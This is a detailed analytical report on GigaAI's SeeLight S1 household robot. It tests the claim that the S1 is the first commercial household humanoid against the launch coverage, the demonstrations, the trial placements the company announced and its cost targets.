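# GigaAI's claim that SeeLight S1 is the first commercial household humanoid robot

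## What GigaAI announced and what its words mean

SeeLight S1 is a household robot from GigaAI, a Chinese AI company. It has two arms on a wheeled base, and GigaAI intends it for chores such as cooking, laundry and tidying. Its Chinese name is 拾光 S1, which some English-language reports spell Shiguang S1. GigaAI presented the robot in Wuhan on 20 May 2026 as China's first general-purpose humanoid for the home. Press reports called it the first commercial robot butler.

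Most robots now in homes clean floors. *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots*, a tech360.tv launch report that draws on the South China Morning Post, put the household robot market at about USD 41 billion a year, dominated by robot vacuum cleaners. These machines are built for one job. A household humanoid has a human-like upper body and two arms so that it can use the cupboards, pans and washing machines people already own and, in principle, do any chore.

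The two descriptions of the S1 combine several claims. The number of chores a robot can do doesn't determine whether it goes on sale or how well it sells, and whether another company was earlier is a separate question.

### The launch and the company

The launch took place in Optics Valley, Wuhan's technology district, according to ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1* (2026). A photograph taken that day, published with Chen and Liu's *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (2026), shows the robot hanging out clothes. Both tech360.tv and eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that GigaAI developed the S1 with two local partners, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance.

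Coverage of the robot uses several names for its maker. GigaAI's Chinese name is 极佳视界 (Jijia Shijie). China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) names the maker as Hubei Giga World Robot Co, and a blog summary, *wuhan debuts shiguang s1 home humanoid robot* (2026), calls it Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics. Both names refer to GigaAI's Hubei subsidiary. Geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* treats the subsidiary and parent as one company. ProPakistani and Gizmochina (2026) call the company GigaBrain, the name of its robot-control model.

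Sources also differ on the title of Zhu Zheng, who has made most of the public statements about the S1. Tech360.tv calls him GigaAI's chief executive. Shen and Du (2026), who interviewed him for the Global Times in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, list him as co-founder, chief scientist and CEO of the SeeLight brand. According to Dou (2026), in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*, GigaAI's chief executive is its founder, Huang Guan, formerly head of visual perception at the driving-chip company Horizon Robotics.

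Dou dates the company's founding to 2023. So does 中华网's *红星美凯龙×国内首个世界模型“独角兽”极佳视界，共探具身智能家居生活解决方案* (2026), a promotional article about GigaAI and a furniture-mall chain. Geekspin gives 2025, as does Humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, a summary of a Fast Company article. The earlier date is more credible because the company's own publicity uses it.

GigaAI specialises in world models, which are neural networks that predict or generate what a scene will look like next. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* shows why they are needed with a generated video in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat. The video generator predicts plausible images but has no lasting record of the dog. World models are appealing in robotics because a robot can generate a likely outcome before it moves, as John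 (2026) explains in *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, an account of work by Yilun Du's group at Harvard.

"World model" is a loose term. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li considers it the most overused in AI, according to 钛媒体's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*. She divides world models into renderers, which produce images for people to view, simulators, which produce physically consistent states, and planners, which produce actions. GigaAI's products come closest to her simulators and planners. Its "world generation" model supplies training data and simulation, and its "world action" model turns predictions into robot movements, according to Gasgoo's *Jijia Vision Secures Another 1 Billion Yuan in Financing*. The company ranks its data in five layers, with internet video at the bottom and recordings from real robots at the top. Robots in homes would add to the top layer, which is one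 reason a company might want them there before they are good at housework.

Housework is also a new line of business for GigaAI. Gasgoo reports that the company supplies driving models under the name DriveDreamer to more than 30 carmakers and autonomous-driving firms. It has a separate series of industrial robots called Maker. Dou mentions an agreement to place 1,000 of those with the car-parts manufacturer Longsheng Technology over three years.

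GigaAI raised 1 billion yuan in March 2026, 1.5 billion in April and another 1 billion in a round it announced on 15 June, less than four weeks after the Wuhan launch. That is 3.5 billion yuan (about USD 518 million) in three months. Dou reports a valuation above 10 billion yuan, and according to Humanoid.guide, Huawei's investment arm is among the backers. The company was raising money in the same weeks it was describing the S1 as a national first, though this does not count against the robot.

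China Daily quotes Huang Quanzhou, head of operations at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, calling the S1's free home trial a key transition from laboratories and factories to real households. The centre is also an interested party, as GigaAI's partner and customer. The two agreed in October 2025 to build a data factory for training robots, and the centre then took delivery of GigaAI's first Maker H01, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. The centre also built and runs a robot shop in Wuhan, 环球网 reported.

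### The robot and its older relative

GigaAI has published few measurements of the S1, but every report describes the same basic layout of two arms above a wheeled chassis, with no legs. The wheels avoid the problem of balance, but Humanoid.guide points out that the arms still have to coordinate their movements and work close to people. The wheels also limit the robot to floors it can roll across.

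For safety, the S1 has what GigaAI calls a compliant control mechanism, but reports differ on when it stops the robot. ProPakistani and Gizmochina, in nearly the same words, write that the robot stops if it accidentally touches a person or pet, and Humanoid.guide also describes a stop on contact. Tech360.tv writes that it freezes on "encountering" pets or children, which could mean before any touch. More reports support the more modest reading, that it stops after contact.

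Zhu told Shen and Du that the S1's planned successor, the SeeLight S2, would have a smaller chassis, longer battery life and arms with a wider operating range, so that it could work in compact kitchens and bathrooms and fetch things from high places. These planned improvements suggest that the S1 has limited battery life and has trouble fitting into small rooms and reaching high shelves.

GigaAI contrasts the S1 with factory robots that repeat fixed instructions. Its GigaBrain model is supposed to take a spoken request, work out the steps and move the robot's arms to carry them out. This type of system is called a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Ye Yun, the subsidiary's vice-president for research and development, told China Daily that the robot also reinterprets its surroundings when someone moves the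 furniture, so it doesn't depend on preset routes.

The S1 may not have been new hardware in May, although the launch suggested it was. GigaAI had unveiled the Maker H01 in November 2025, which Gasgoo's delivery report describes as a platform for industrial, commercial and domestic use. Stuff, a technology site, looked for the S1 on GigaAI's website and found only the "extremely similar-looking" Maker H01, with no figures for strength or weight. However, Dou lists the two as separate products, the S1 for homes and the H01 for industry, and Gasgoo assigns them to separate product series.

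The S1 and the H01 probably share a design, with the S1 renamed and perhaps modified for household use, but this is a guess based on appearance and timing. Only a parts list or a side-by-side specification could show whether they are the same machine, and GigaAI has not provided either. The answer matters slightly to GigaAI's claim. If the S1 is a renamed H01, then a robot that GigaAI introduced for several settings became a "household" robot mainly through its training and marketing.

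### Who said "first"

The earliest English reports, published by ProPakistani and Gizmochina on 21 May, do not use the word "humanoid". Both said, without attribution, that China had launched its "first general-purpose household robot". tech360.tv called the S1 the country's first general-purpose household humanoid, also without attribution. On 25 May, eWeek presented the phrase as GigaAI's description of its product.

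The Chinese wording varies in the same way. 中新网's headline, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*, uses "the country's first general-purpose household robot", without "humanoid". The June article on 中华网, a commercial web portal, uses the longer phrase 全国首个面向家庭场景的通用人形机器人 ("the country's first general-purpose humanoid robot for household settings"). That article reads as publicity for GigaAI and its partner, so together with eWeek's attribution, it is good evidence that the company endorses the longer phrase.

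The claim's qualifiers changed as other outlets repeated it. The Global Times headline on Shen and Du's article refers to "China's first general-purpose humanoid robot". Without the word "household", that would make the S1 the first in any setting, including factories, which is more than GigaAI is on record as claiming. The article itself makes a much narrower claim, credited to the news service chinanews.com, that the S1 is the first such robot to enter real household settings on a trial basis. In the same week, eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026) credited Chinese media with the claim that this was the country's first large-scale trial of a general-purpose robot in real homes. Gasgoo's funding report describes the industry's first 100-unit order for home use. Trials, orders and product launches are different events, so being first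 at one does not prove being first at another.

The evidence that GigaAI itself used the word "commercial" is weaker. Humanoid.guide, relying on Fast Company, writes that GigaAI describes the S1 as "a commercial robotic butler for household chores". The phrase comes through two intermediaries, and Humanoid.guide does not put it in quotation marks, so "commercial" may be a journalist's word. The phrase also does not include "first". According to the same article, the robot will not reach shops until June 2027, so "commercial" could at most describe a plan.

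GigaAI's known statements do not include the phrase "first commercial". The popular phrase seems to combine "first" from the Chinese launch wording with "commercial" from Fast Company. tech360.tv's launch report contradicts it, saying in effect that no humanoid for household errands was commercially available. By that account, the S1 could still become the first, but it was not yet for sale either.

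In August 2026 the company did make a claim that sounds commercial. A second promotional article, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), calls SeeLight 首个在家庭场景中规模化运营的C端机器人品牌, "the first consumer robot brand operating at scale in household settings". Much of the article is in the first person plural ("what we want to do..."), so the wording is almost certainly the company's.

The sentence is worded well for marketing. "Consumer" (C端, the consumer end of the market) refers to the intended customer, whether or not anyone has paid. "Operating" includes robots that the company itself places and looks after. The article gives no number for "at scale", and the claim no longer includes the words "general-purpose" and "humanoid". Read literally, the claim is false, because several brands had long before put robot vacuum cleaners, which are also consumer products, into homes in far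 greater numbers. It can be true only if "robot" has an unstated meaning closer to the S1.

### What the words have to mean

The industry is divided on whether a robot with wheels counts as a humanoid. Astribot, another Chinese company, makes a wheeled household robot also called S1. heise online's *Chinese robot Astribot S1 performs household tasks* calls it "semi-humanoid", while New Atlas' *Humanoid homebot tackles impressive array of household chores* calls it a humanoid. Among manufacturers, ROBOTERA (2026) advertises a "wheeled humanoid robot", and Pudu Robotics (2026) calls its D7 "semi-humanoid".

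It seems fairest to use "household humanoid" for any home robot with a human-like upper body and two arms, even if it moves on wheels, because housework depends mostly on arms and reach. GigaAI's robot meets this definition, but the definition also allows other companies' wheeled robots, including Astribot's, so there are more possible predecessors.

"General-purpose" is the hardest part of the claim to meet. It should mean that a robot can do many different chores, including ones it wasn't specifically built or trained for. A long list of demonstrated chores isn't enough to show this, because engineers can train a robot on each one. Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied-intelligence centre at the Shenzhen research institute AIRS, similarly argues in an interview for the People's Daily overseas edition that companies cannot train a separate system for every home, and that how quickly a robot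 adapts to new tasks matters more than how many skills it has (苏, 2026, *居家机器人，何时进家门？*).

GigaAI's explanation fits that standard. Zhu told Shen and Du that dancing and flips rely mainly on a robot's "cerebellum", which engineers can train in virtual environments, whereas household work needs a "brain" that understands its surroundings, plans and keeps learning across changing homes. This describes the ability a general-purpose robot would need, but it isn't evidence that the S1 has that ability.

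Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance for some or all of a task, complicates any such evidence because a teleoperated robot can look just like an autonomous one on video. Companies do not always hide the practice. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list about teaching AI, describes human operators for the American-marketed robot Neo as an interim strategy until its maker, 1X, has enough training data for autonomy. A robot under remote control can still fold the laundry, but this doesn't show how general its software is, so judging a demonstration requires knowing whether a person was controlling the robot.

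A "household" robot can mean one designed for homes or one that works in them. GigaAI's launch supports the first sense. The second is harder to meet, as people in the Chinese industry acknowledge. Huang Qingqiu (黄青虬), co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that he would build up robots' abilities in hotels and serviced apartments first, with the home as the end point. Liu worries less about any single action than about whether a robot can keep finishing tasks safely and reliably as conditions change around it. The article gives a small example from the exhibition floor, where a robot dog failed to demonstrate that it could find lost objects because of passing crowds.

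GigaAI's partner in Hubei also expects widespread home use to take years. Huang Quanzhou told China Daily that humanoids would become more common in high-end residential communities and care institutions within one to three years, and would increasingly enter ordinary homes over five years and beyond.

"Commercial" is best taken to mean that a company supplies the robot to customers for payment, whether by sale, rental or paid service. A free trial does not qualify, though the company usually gets data and feedback in return, and a pre-order qualifies only once the robot arrives. Some Chinese engineers apply a stricter standard. Jiang Zheyuan, founder of the robot maker 松延动力, told 环球网 that a robot becomes a true consumer product when it meets an essential need in people's lives. Yan Zhi, of a national engineering centre for robot vision and control, said in the same report that individuals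 who buy robots now mostly get an advanced electronic toy. Both comments concern usefulness, which can be assessed separately from whether people pay, so a disappointing robot that people pay for still counts as commercial.

The Chinese phrase 全国首个 means "first in the country", so an earlier foreign robot would not refute it, though it would refute a claim to be first in the world. The global field was crowded before GigaAI arrived. In February, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) described pre-orders for Neo, which 1X was already promoting as the "world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot". Within China, the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission had also claimed a related first. In March, two months before the Wuhan launch, its *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) announced that the nation's first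 home cleaning robot had entered the consumer service market, working alongside a professional cleaner.

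## What the S1 does in the company's video and in front of reporters

GigaAI has shown the S1 at work in a promotional video and in a Wuhan apartment, where journalists watched it on 5 June 2026. The video shows far more chores, but the apartment visit is better evidence because an outsider gave the robot an order and timed the result.

### The promotional video

China Daily describes a video that follows a household through a day. In the morning the S1 makes the bed, warms bread in a microwave, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the table. Once the residents have left for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and then cleans its hands with wet wipes. It hangs out the laundry, folds the clothes when they are dry, and straightens the sofa and tea table. Finally it feeds the fish and waters the plants.

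Reports from the launch list somewhat different chores. tech360.tv and Oneindia's *China Launches AI Robot Maid Capable Of Cooking, Mopping, Folding Clothes* both mention chopping vegetables and opening curtains, which China Daily does not. Neither mentions the toilet, the fish or the plants. GigaAI may have released more than one video, or journalists may have picked different scenes from the same one. Together the reports list about fifteen chores.

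That would be a wide range for any household robot, but an edited video can't show that the S1 does these things reliably or alone. The video must be edited, because the clothes go from the washing machine to dry and folded, which takes hours. Editors can speed up the playback and cut failed attempts, so viewers can't tell how many tries the robot needed to make the bed. Staff can also put the pan, eggs and milk exactly where the robot needs them before filming starts.

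Teleoperation is harder to detect, and it is a normal part of training these robots. *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026), in the People's Daily overseas edition, describes the process at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, GigaAI's partner. A trainer stands behind a robot and uses a hand controller to make it pick goods off a supermarket shelf. Cameras on the robot's wrists record images while the system logs its joint movements. Other trainers wear virtual-reality headsets and act out the movements themselves. Staff discard the useless recordings, label the rest and use them to train a model to imitate the movements. The article doesn't mention the S1, and nothing in it suggests that GigaAI filmed its video this way. But it shows that GigaAI's partner routinely uses remote control, so a viewer can't rule it out in the video.

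China Daily, tech360.tv and Oneindia do not report how many takes the video needed, how fast it plays or whether anyone was operating the robot. Geekspin treats the footage as an event that somebody witnessed, writing that the robot "recently demonstrated" a full morning routine in a real apartment, but the evidence it describes is the promotional footage.

### The press visit on 5 June

Wu Yili, a reporter for China News Service, told the S1 in person to fetch some bread and then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food was on the table in less than eight minutes. Wu's article, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (2026), describes a 150-square-metre apartment and a robot 1.67 metres tall, with grippers for hands, that moved steadily and almost silently.

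Shen and Du, citing China News Service's website, add that the demonstration took place in a model apartment, with two S1s working at the same time. One fetched and heated the food, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. According to eWeek, GigaAI says the robots learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training. Wu's article describes only the food order in any detail, so the evidence for the laundry is second-hand.

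Still, the demonstration shows much more than the video does. The robot had to complete a whole sequence, including a microwave door and a hot dish, in real time and in front of a stranger. The individual actions are also hard. Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University quoted by Shen and Du, says grasping objects and folding clothes can be harder for a machine than playing Go.

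The two accounts differ on what the robot was told to do. In Shen and Du's version, the command was "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast," which left the robot to choose the bread and chicken and plan what to do with them. Wu's order named the food, the appliance and the sequence, which left much less to plan. The robot may have received both commands during the day, but Wu's wording is safer to rely on for the eight-minute run because Wu was the person speaking.

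Neither account reports whether staff had laid out the food beforehand, whether the robots had failed at anything earlier in the day, or whether Wu was free to ask for something else. Wu writes that the S1 completes its chores independently, without describing any check for a remote operator. The eight minutes also include the microwave's running time, which neither article gives, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly the robot itself works. (Later reports from people who have used household robots are a better guide to that.)

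### Fifteen chores and seven subtasks

Wu writes that the S1 can independently complete seven "subtasks", a smaller number than any in the publicity. He names four: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning the tabletop. The table lists them alongside the chores in the video and the June demonstration.

| Chore | Company video | Press visit | Among the four named subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
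| Heating food | Yes (bread) | Yes (chicken) | Yes |
| Folding clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Washing dishes | Not listed | Yes, by dishwasher | Yes |
| Clearing or cleaning a table | Straightens a tea table | Yes | Yes |
| Emptying a dryer, filling a wardrobe | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Chopping vegetables, frying eggs | Yes | No | No |
| Making the bed | Yes | No | No |
| Loading a washing machine, hanging out laundry | Yes | No | No |
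| Cleaning the toilet | Yes | No | No |
| Watering plants | Yes | No | No |
| Feeding fish | Yes | No | No; staff were still teaching it |

Three subtasks remain unnamed. They could include some of the video's other chores, but not all of them unless GigaAI counts very broadly, for example by treating all laundry work as one subtask. Cooking, bed-making and toilet cleaning are the most impressive scenes in the video, and it seems odd that Wu would name tabletop cleaning ahead of them if the robot could do them on request. This is an inference from a short list in a news article, but the demonstration also supports it, since all the tasks in it were heating, clearing, loading or folding.

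Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, told Wu that the team was "currently teaching" the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys. Three days after the visit, China Daily published a description of the video, in which the S1 already feeds fish.

There are innocent explanations. The robot may have managed it once for the camera and still have been too unreliable to count. The team may have trained it on one tank before starting on others. Or a person may have guided the arms during filming, as trainers do when they collect data. In any of these cases, a scene in the video shows that the S1's arms once made those movements, but not that an owner could ask for the chore and expect it done.

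In early July, the Science and Technology Daily feature *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026) reported that in tests at an Optics Valley housing community, the S1 could sort and fold clothes, fetch and put away tableware, tidy the kitchen, return things to their places on a table and carry items between rooms. It also mentioned longer tasks involving companionship. Cooking, bed-making and toilet cleaning are again absent, which supports the narrower picture of what the S1 does. The feature does not say that its reporters watched any of these chores, and the photographs came from GigaAI, so this list is also best treated as the company's.

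### GigaAI's argument that the robot is general

GigaAI says the short list of chores matters less than how the S1 does them. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that the robot "is not completing pre-written scripts" but working out the steps of each request itself. If that is right, it should be able to take on new chores fairly easily, because it would use the same abilities for all of them.

Wu did see part of this when the robot followed a spoken order with the correct actions. But a simpler system would produce the same result. Engineers could train a separate skill for each chore and add software that picks the right skill when it recognises "bread" or "chicken". Each skill could adjust to the exact position of the plate, so it wouldn't be a script in Zhu's sense, but the robot would still be limited to the chores the engineers had prepared. One way to distinguish the two systems would be to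 ask for something outside the seven subtasks, and neither account of the visit describes anyone doing so.

Ye Yun, the research head at GigaAI's Hubei subsidiary, told China Daily that the S1 continues until its task is finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. This would be valuable in a home with children or pets, but Ye is the only source for the claim. A visitor could have tested it in a few seconds, yet neither Wu's account nor Shen and Du's describes anyone moving the plate or blocking the robot's way.

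According to Ye, the robot adjusts "in real time" when furniture is rearranged. Wu's article describes a slower process. When the S1 first enters a home, it scans the rooms, builds a three-dimensional map and identifies where the furniture is. If the layout changes later, the owner tells it to "relearn the environment" and it updates the map within a few minutes, without a visit from an engineer. Both accounts could be true if the robot detects small changes by itself but needs a new scan for large ones. Wu presents the process as fact but doesn't describe seeing it, so this too probably came from GigaAI's staff during the visit.

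Remapping a room, even perfectly, is only the easier half of the problem. Once the S1 has located the fridge, it still has to work out how hard to pull on an unfamiliar door. Ye makes much the same point to 房 and colleagues with the example of a cup of water. A robot can easily understand the words "pass me that cup of water", but they don't specify how to locate the cup in three dimensions, grip it with the right force, keep it level if it is full, and let go only when the other person has hold of it.

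GigaAI's proposed solution is to train a single model in stages, which Ye calls an algorithm pyramid:

- In the first stage the model learns from very large amounts of data, including internet video, to predict how the physical world behaves.
- The second stage links those predictions to movements, using recordings of people and robots along with simulated data.
- In the last stage the robot practises and the model adjusts according to what worked, a method called reinforcement learning.

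A model with this background is meant to adapt to each home, so that nobody has to program the robot for each one. Ye says that in the second stage, GigaAI's model matches the performance of training on the full data set with about a tenth of the experimental data. The article doesn't give the tasks or scores behind that figure. If the figure holds up, the S1 can learn a chore from fewer examples, but that doesn't show it can do a chore with no examples.

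Zhu has been more cautious about the technology than the word "general-purpose" suggests. In 网易's *【百家民企说】极佳视界朱政：家庭机器人售价5至10万较合理* (2026), published less than four weeks after the launch, he said that the "brain" models household robots need are still at an early stage. He listed data collection, training methods and running the model on the robot itself as unsolved problems. He also compared the household robot to ChatGPT, saying this product would mark the point where physical AI works about as well as an ordinary person. The seven subtasks fall far short of that level of ability.

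### Training in the apartment where the robots perform

The two S1s had practised in the model apartment for up to a month, on the same chores they performed in the June demonstration. The demonstration therefore didn't test them on a new chore or in an unseen home, meaning one from which no data went into the robot's training.

Wu says that heating food consists of more than ten steps, such as gripping, opening a door and timing, and that each step takes around a thousand rounds of training or more. That makes at least ten thousand rounds for one subtask. If a round takes half a minute on a real robot, the total is more than 80 hours. Some of the training may have happened in simulation, where it takes much less time, but the article doesn't say how much of it did.

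The implications depend on how much of the training carries over to other homes. If the S1 mostly learned about microwaves in general, it might need only an afternoon of training in the next kitchen, and calling it general-purpose would be optimistic but reasonable. The company would have to repeat much of the work in every home if the robot mostly learned to use this microwave on this counter. Asking the same two robots to make the same breakfast in a second apartment, with no further training, would largely settle the question. The demonstration can't, and 房 and colleagues are wary for the same reason. They write that getting a few tasks to work in one community is still far from suiting thousands of households.

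Wang He, founder of the robot maker Galbot, proposed a stricter standard at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. He argued that robots should manage common skills they have never specifically learned, and that ordinary users should be able to teach them new movements, KrASIA reported. Wang was promoting his own robot, so he had reasons to define progress this way, but his test fits the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose". The S1 had not passed it in public as of June 2026, when GigaAI's staff were adding its new skills one at a time.

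GigaAI replies that the robot isn't finished. Zhu and Ye both say that the S1 keeps learning through use, and Ye adds that it "becomes smarter over time". This is partly fair, because a new housekeeper also has to learn where the plates go, and that doesn't make them a specialist in one kitchen. But unlike the S1, a housekeeper needs to be shown only once or twice.

Ye seems to have described two kinds of learning. He told China Daily that GigaAI will, with users' consent, collect data while the robot works and use it to find faults and make upgrades. That sounds like engineers improving the model centrally and sending out new versions. His remarks to 房 and colleagues about robots that continually improve themselves in real environments suggest that the robot learns directly from its own successes and failures. Central updates would eventually help every S1, but a family whose robot can't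 open their particular dishwasher this week would need the direct kind of learning, which no reporter has described seeing.

GigaAI's plans for giving its robots more experience only partly involve housework. In August it announced trials in furniture malls, whose showrooms are laid out like homes, and 中华网's promotional article says that such real settings will improve the model. The article lists the robots' jobs as greeting visitors, guiding them and patrolling the floor, which would give the robots practice at moving among people but very little at handling dishes or clothes.

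## Who has had an S1 and on what terms

GigaAI has announced far more placements of the S1 than anyone outside the company has confirmed. Journalists watched two of the robots in a model apartment in June 2026, and in August the company reported that the S1 was working in a Wuhan housing community. No known report names a family that lives with an S1 or a customer who has paid for one.

### Two groups of a hundred

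Coverage of the S1 often mentions the number 100, which refers to at least two plans. One was to put 100 robots into housing for high-tech workers in Optics Valley from late May. The other was to offer a free trial to 100 ordinary families, including families with elderly people, children or pets. In June GigaAI also announced a "hundred-unit order", reported in 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), an article about the company's latest funding round. That order may cover the Optics Valley robots or a separate batch.

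| Date (2026) | Source | What GigaAI announced | What a witness saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | tech360.tv | 100 robots in high-tech workers' housing from that month; free family tests from the first half of 2027 | Nothing yet |
| 7 June | Shen and Du | First 100 robots in "household testing"; real households from the third quarter of 2026 | Two robots in a model apartment |
| 8 June | China Daily | 100 free trials in ordinary homes from the third quarter | Nothing further |
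| 15 June | 智东西 | A hundred-unit order; operation "at scale" from the third quarter | No buyer named |
| Early July | 房 and colleagues | Tests in an Optics Valley housing community | No resident quoted |
| 25 August | 中华网 | S1 at work in the 光谷之寓 community; trials planned in furniture malls | No resident quoted |

Reports disagree about whose homes the first 100 robots were for. tech360.tv describes housing reserved for employees in high-tech industries, and eWeek mentions employee housing linked to high-tech industrial zones. Humanoid.guide calls the same places "employees' homes" and treats this stage as internal testing, which makes it sound as if GigaAI was sending the robots home with its own staff. The first version is more likely to be right because it goes back to a Wuhan newspaper, Changjiang Daily, and GigaAI's own publicity later placed the S1 in a housing community. The difference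 matters because GigaAI's engineers could fix a stuck robot at home, while a tenant would have to call someone.

The date for the family trial also moved. In May, Zhu Zheng, who runs the SeeLight brand, expected free tests with Wuhan families "as early as the first half of 2027", according to tech360.tv. On 7 June he told Shen and Du that trials would open to real households in the third quarter of 2026, and China Daily gave the same quarter the next day. Geekspin lists China Daily among its sources but kept the 2027 date. The 2026 date has better support because it comes from a direct quotation and a second newspaper also reported it. GigaAI doesn't seem to have explained why it brought the trial forward.

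The number of families is less certain, because only China Daily puts it at 100. The May reports use that number for the workers' housing and give none for the families, so China Daily's reporters could have merged the two plans. But Zhu described the third-quarter trial to Shen and Du as including homes with elderly residents and children, which matches the family trial and not the workers' housing. It therefore seems best to treat the families and the workers' housing as two groups.

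### What "entered households" meant

Shen and Du wrote that the first 100 robots "have entered household testing", but their article described only the two in the model apartment and ended with Zhu's promise that real households would follow later in the year. eWeek's headline said GigaAI was sending 100 robots "into homes", but its article put them in "model homes". It credited this partly to China Daily, whose article described the household trial as a plan. A week later, Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) still used the future tense for all 100.

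Some of the confusion probably comes from the Chinese word 场景, which means a scene or setting. GigaAI often refers to 真实家庭场景, "real household settings", and a furnished apartment with a working kitchen is arguably one even if nobody lives there. Wu worded the China News Service headline more carefully, describing the robot as "opening for trial experience" (开启体验) in Wuhan, which fits a demonstration apartment.

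GigaAI's boldest wording leaves out the word "setting". 智东西 calls the S1 全球首个进入真实家庭的通用人形机器人, the world's first general-purpose humanoid robot to enter real homes. The claim is worldwide, so an earlier foreign robot could disprove it. It is also hard to reconcile with what Zhu told Shen and Du eight days earlier, when he described trials in real households as still to come. Both statements can be true only if the robots in the workers' housing already shared apartments with tenants, and GigaAI has not claimed that they did.

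The housing community seems to be real. In 中华网's August article, GigaAI names it as 光谷之寓, roughly "Optics Valley Residence", and says the S1 has started work there "in real home settings". The July feature in Science and Technology Daily also places the robot's tests in an Optics Valley community. Neither article gives the number of robots or apartments or quotes a tenant.

A company can truthfully announce that its robots are in workers' housing when no worker lives with them, as a similar project in Beijing shows. Beijing Daily's *为了更好走进真实世界 机器人“安家”社区人才公寓* (2026) describes robots that have "moved in" to an apartment block for skilled workers in the city's Haidian district. They are in two furnished apartments that the block's owner lent to Shengshu Technology, an AI company, for collecting training data. When the reporters visited, a trainer was sitting next to a robot and controlling its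 arms as it scrubbed a cup. GigaAI's arrangement in Wuhan may be quite different.

An eWeek report that users had seen "the robot" spill water while picking up a mug appears to describe S1 users, but it can't count as evidence that anyone has had an S1 at home. The complaint comes from Shen and Du, who attributed it to other media and to people who had tried "robots' housekeeping services", without naming the S1. Those people may well have tried another company's robot.

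### The hundred-unit order

The order is the closest GigaAI has come to announcing a sale. According to 智东西, the S1 had "won the country's first hundred-unit order for real household settings" and would begin operating at scale in the third quarter. The wording is almost certainly the company's. *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地*, a report on the same funding round in the financial newspaper 证券时报, shares whole sentences with 智东西's article, so both outlets probably worked from the same press release. The 证券时报 report left out the order.

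The description of the order then changed in translation. In English, Dou reported that the S1 had "received about 100 orders" and would begin "mass delivery". The Chinese phrase 百台订单 means an order for a hundred units, which a single customer could place, whereas "about 100 orders" suggests something like a hundred customers. "Mass delivery" is also stronger than 规模化运营 ("operation at scale"), because a company can operate robots that it still owns.

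No report names the buyer. A hundred separate families seem unlikely, because 智东西's article mentions a booking channel for home users only for the next model, the S2, and that channel had not opened yet. An institution is more plausible, such as the company that manages the workers' housing or the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which had already taken delivery of GigaAI's industrial robot. The order and the plan for the workers' housing both involve a hundred robots, so they may be the same machines, though this is a guess.

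If the innovation centre was the buyer, the order would be weak evidence of demand, because the centre helped to develop the S1. An order from an independent landlord would be stronger evidence, because it would show that someone with no stake in the robot thought it worth having. The customer would still be a business, not a household.

It is also unclear whether anyone paid for the robots. The reports mention no price, deposit or contract date, and GigaAI could have afforded to supply them free of charge. Zhu's statements in May imply that each S1 cost about USD 29,400 in hardware, so a hundred would cost about USD 2.9 million, less than 1 per cent of the USD 518 million the company had just raised. The presence of S1s in a housing community is therefore not evidence that anyone bought them.

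Indirect evidence weakly suggests that GigaAI had not delivered 100 S1s in Wuhan at one go by 6 August. On that day another Wuhan company handed over patrol robots at the innovation centre, and its co-founder called the batch of nearly 100 the largest single robot delivery in central China so far, as 第一财经's *华中地区最大规模机器人在光谷集中交付* (2026) reported. But GigaAI could have delivered its robots a few at a time, or the co-founder may not have known about them. Only 30 of the "nearly 100" patrol robots changed hands that day, so numbers of this kind need checking.

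GigaAI's earlier deliveries don't support its claim about the S1. The "large-scale deliveries" that Gasgoo reported were of Maker H01s and began months before the S1's launch. Even if the S1 turns out to be a renamed H01, those shipments aren't evidence that households wanted one.

### What an S1 would cost

GigaAI has published a target for the S1's cost but no firm retail price. According to tech360.tv, Zhu aimed to get the "hardware price" below USD 14,700 by June 2027, about half what it was in May 2026. At the exchange rate China Daily used, the target is just under 100,000 yuan, and the May 2026 cost was about 200,000 yuan.

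Humanoid.guide, following Fast Company, gives the same month and nearly the same figure, but as a shop price. It says the S1 would reach stores in June 2027 at about USD 15,000 if the earlier stages went to plan. Both accounts probably come from the same remarks by Zhu, and a target for the hardware cost may have been repeated as a shop price. A shop price would normally also have to cover software, delivery, repairs and the retailer's share. GigaAI could still sell at USD 15,000 if it accepted a loss on each robot, as companies sometimes do to get a new product into use.

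In the same statements, Zhu said he expected "significant breakthroughs" in selling household robots by 2028. This doesn't rule out a few sales in mid-2027, but it suggests that he saw June 2027 more as a cost milestone than as the start of a large business.

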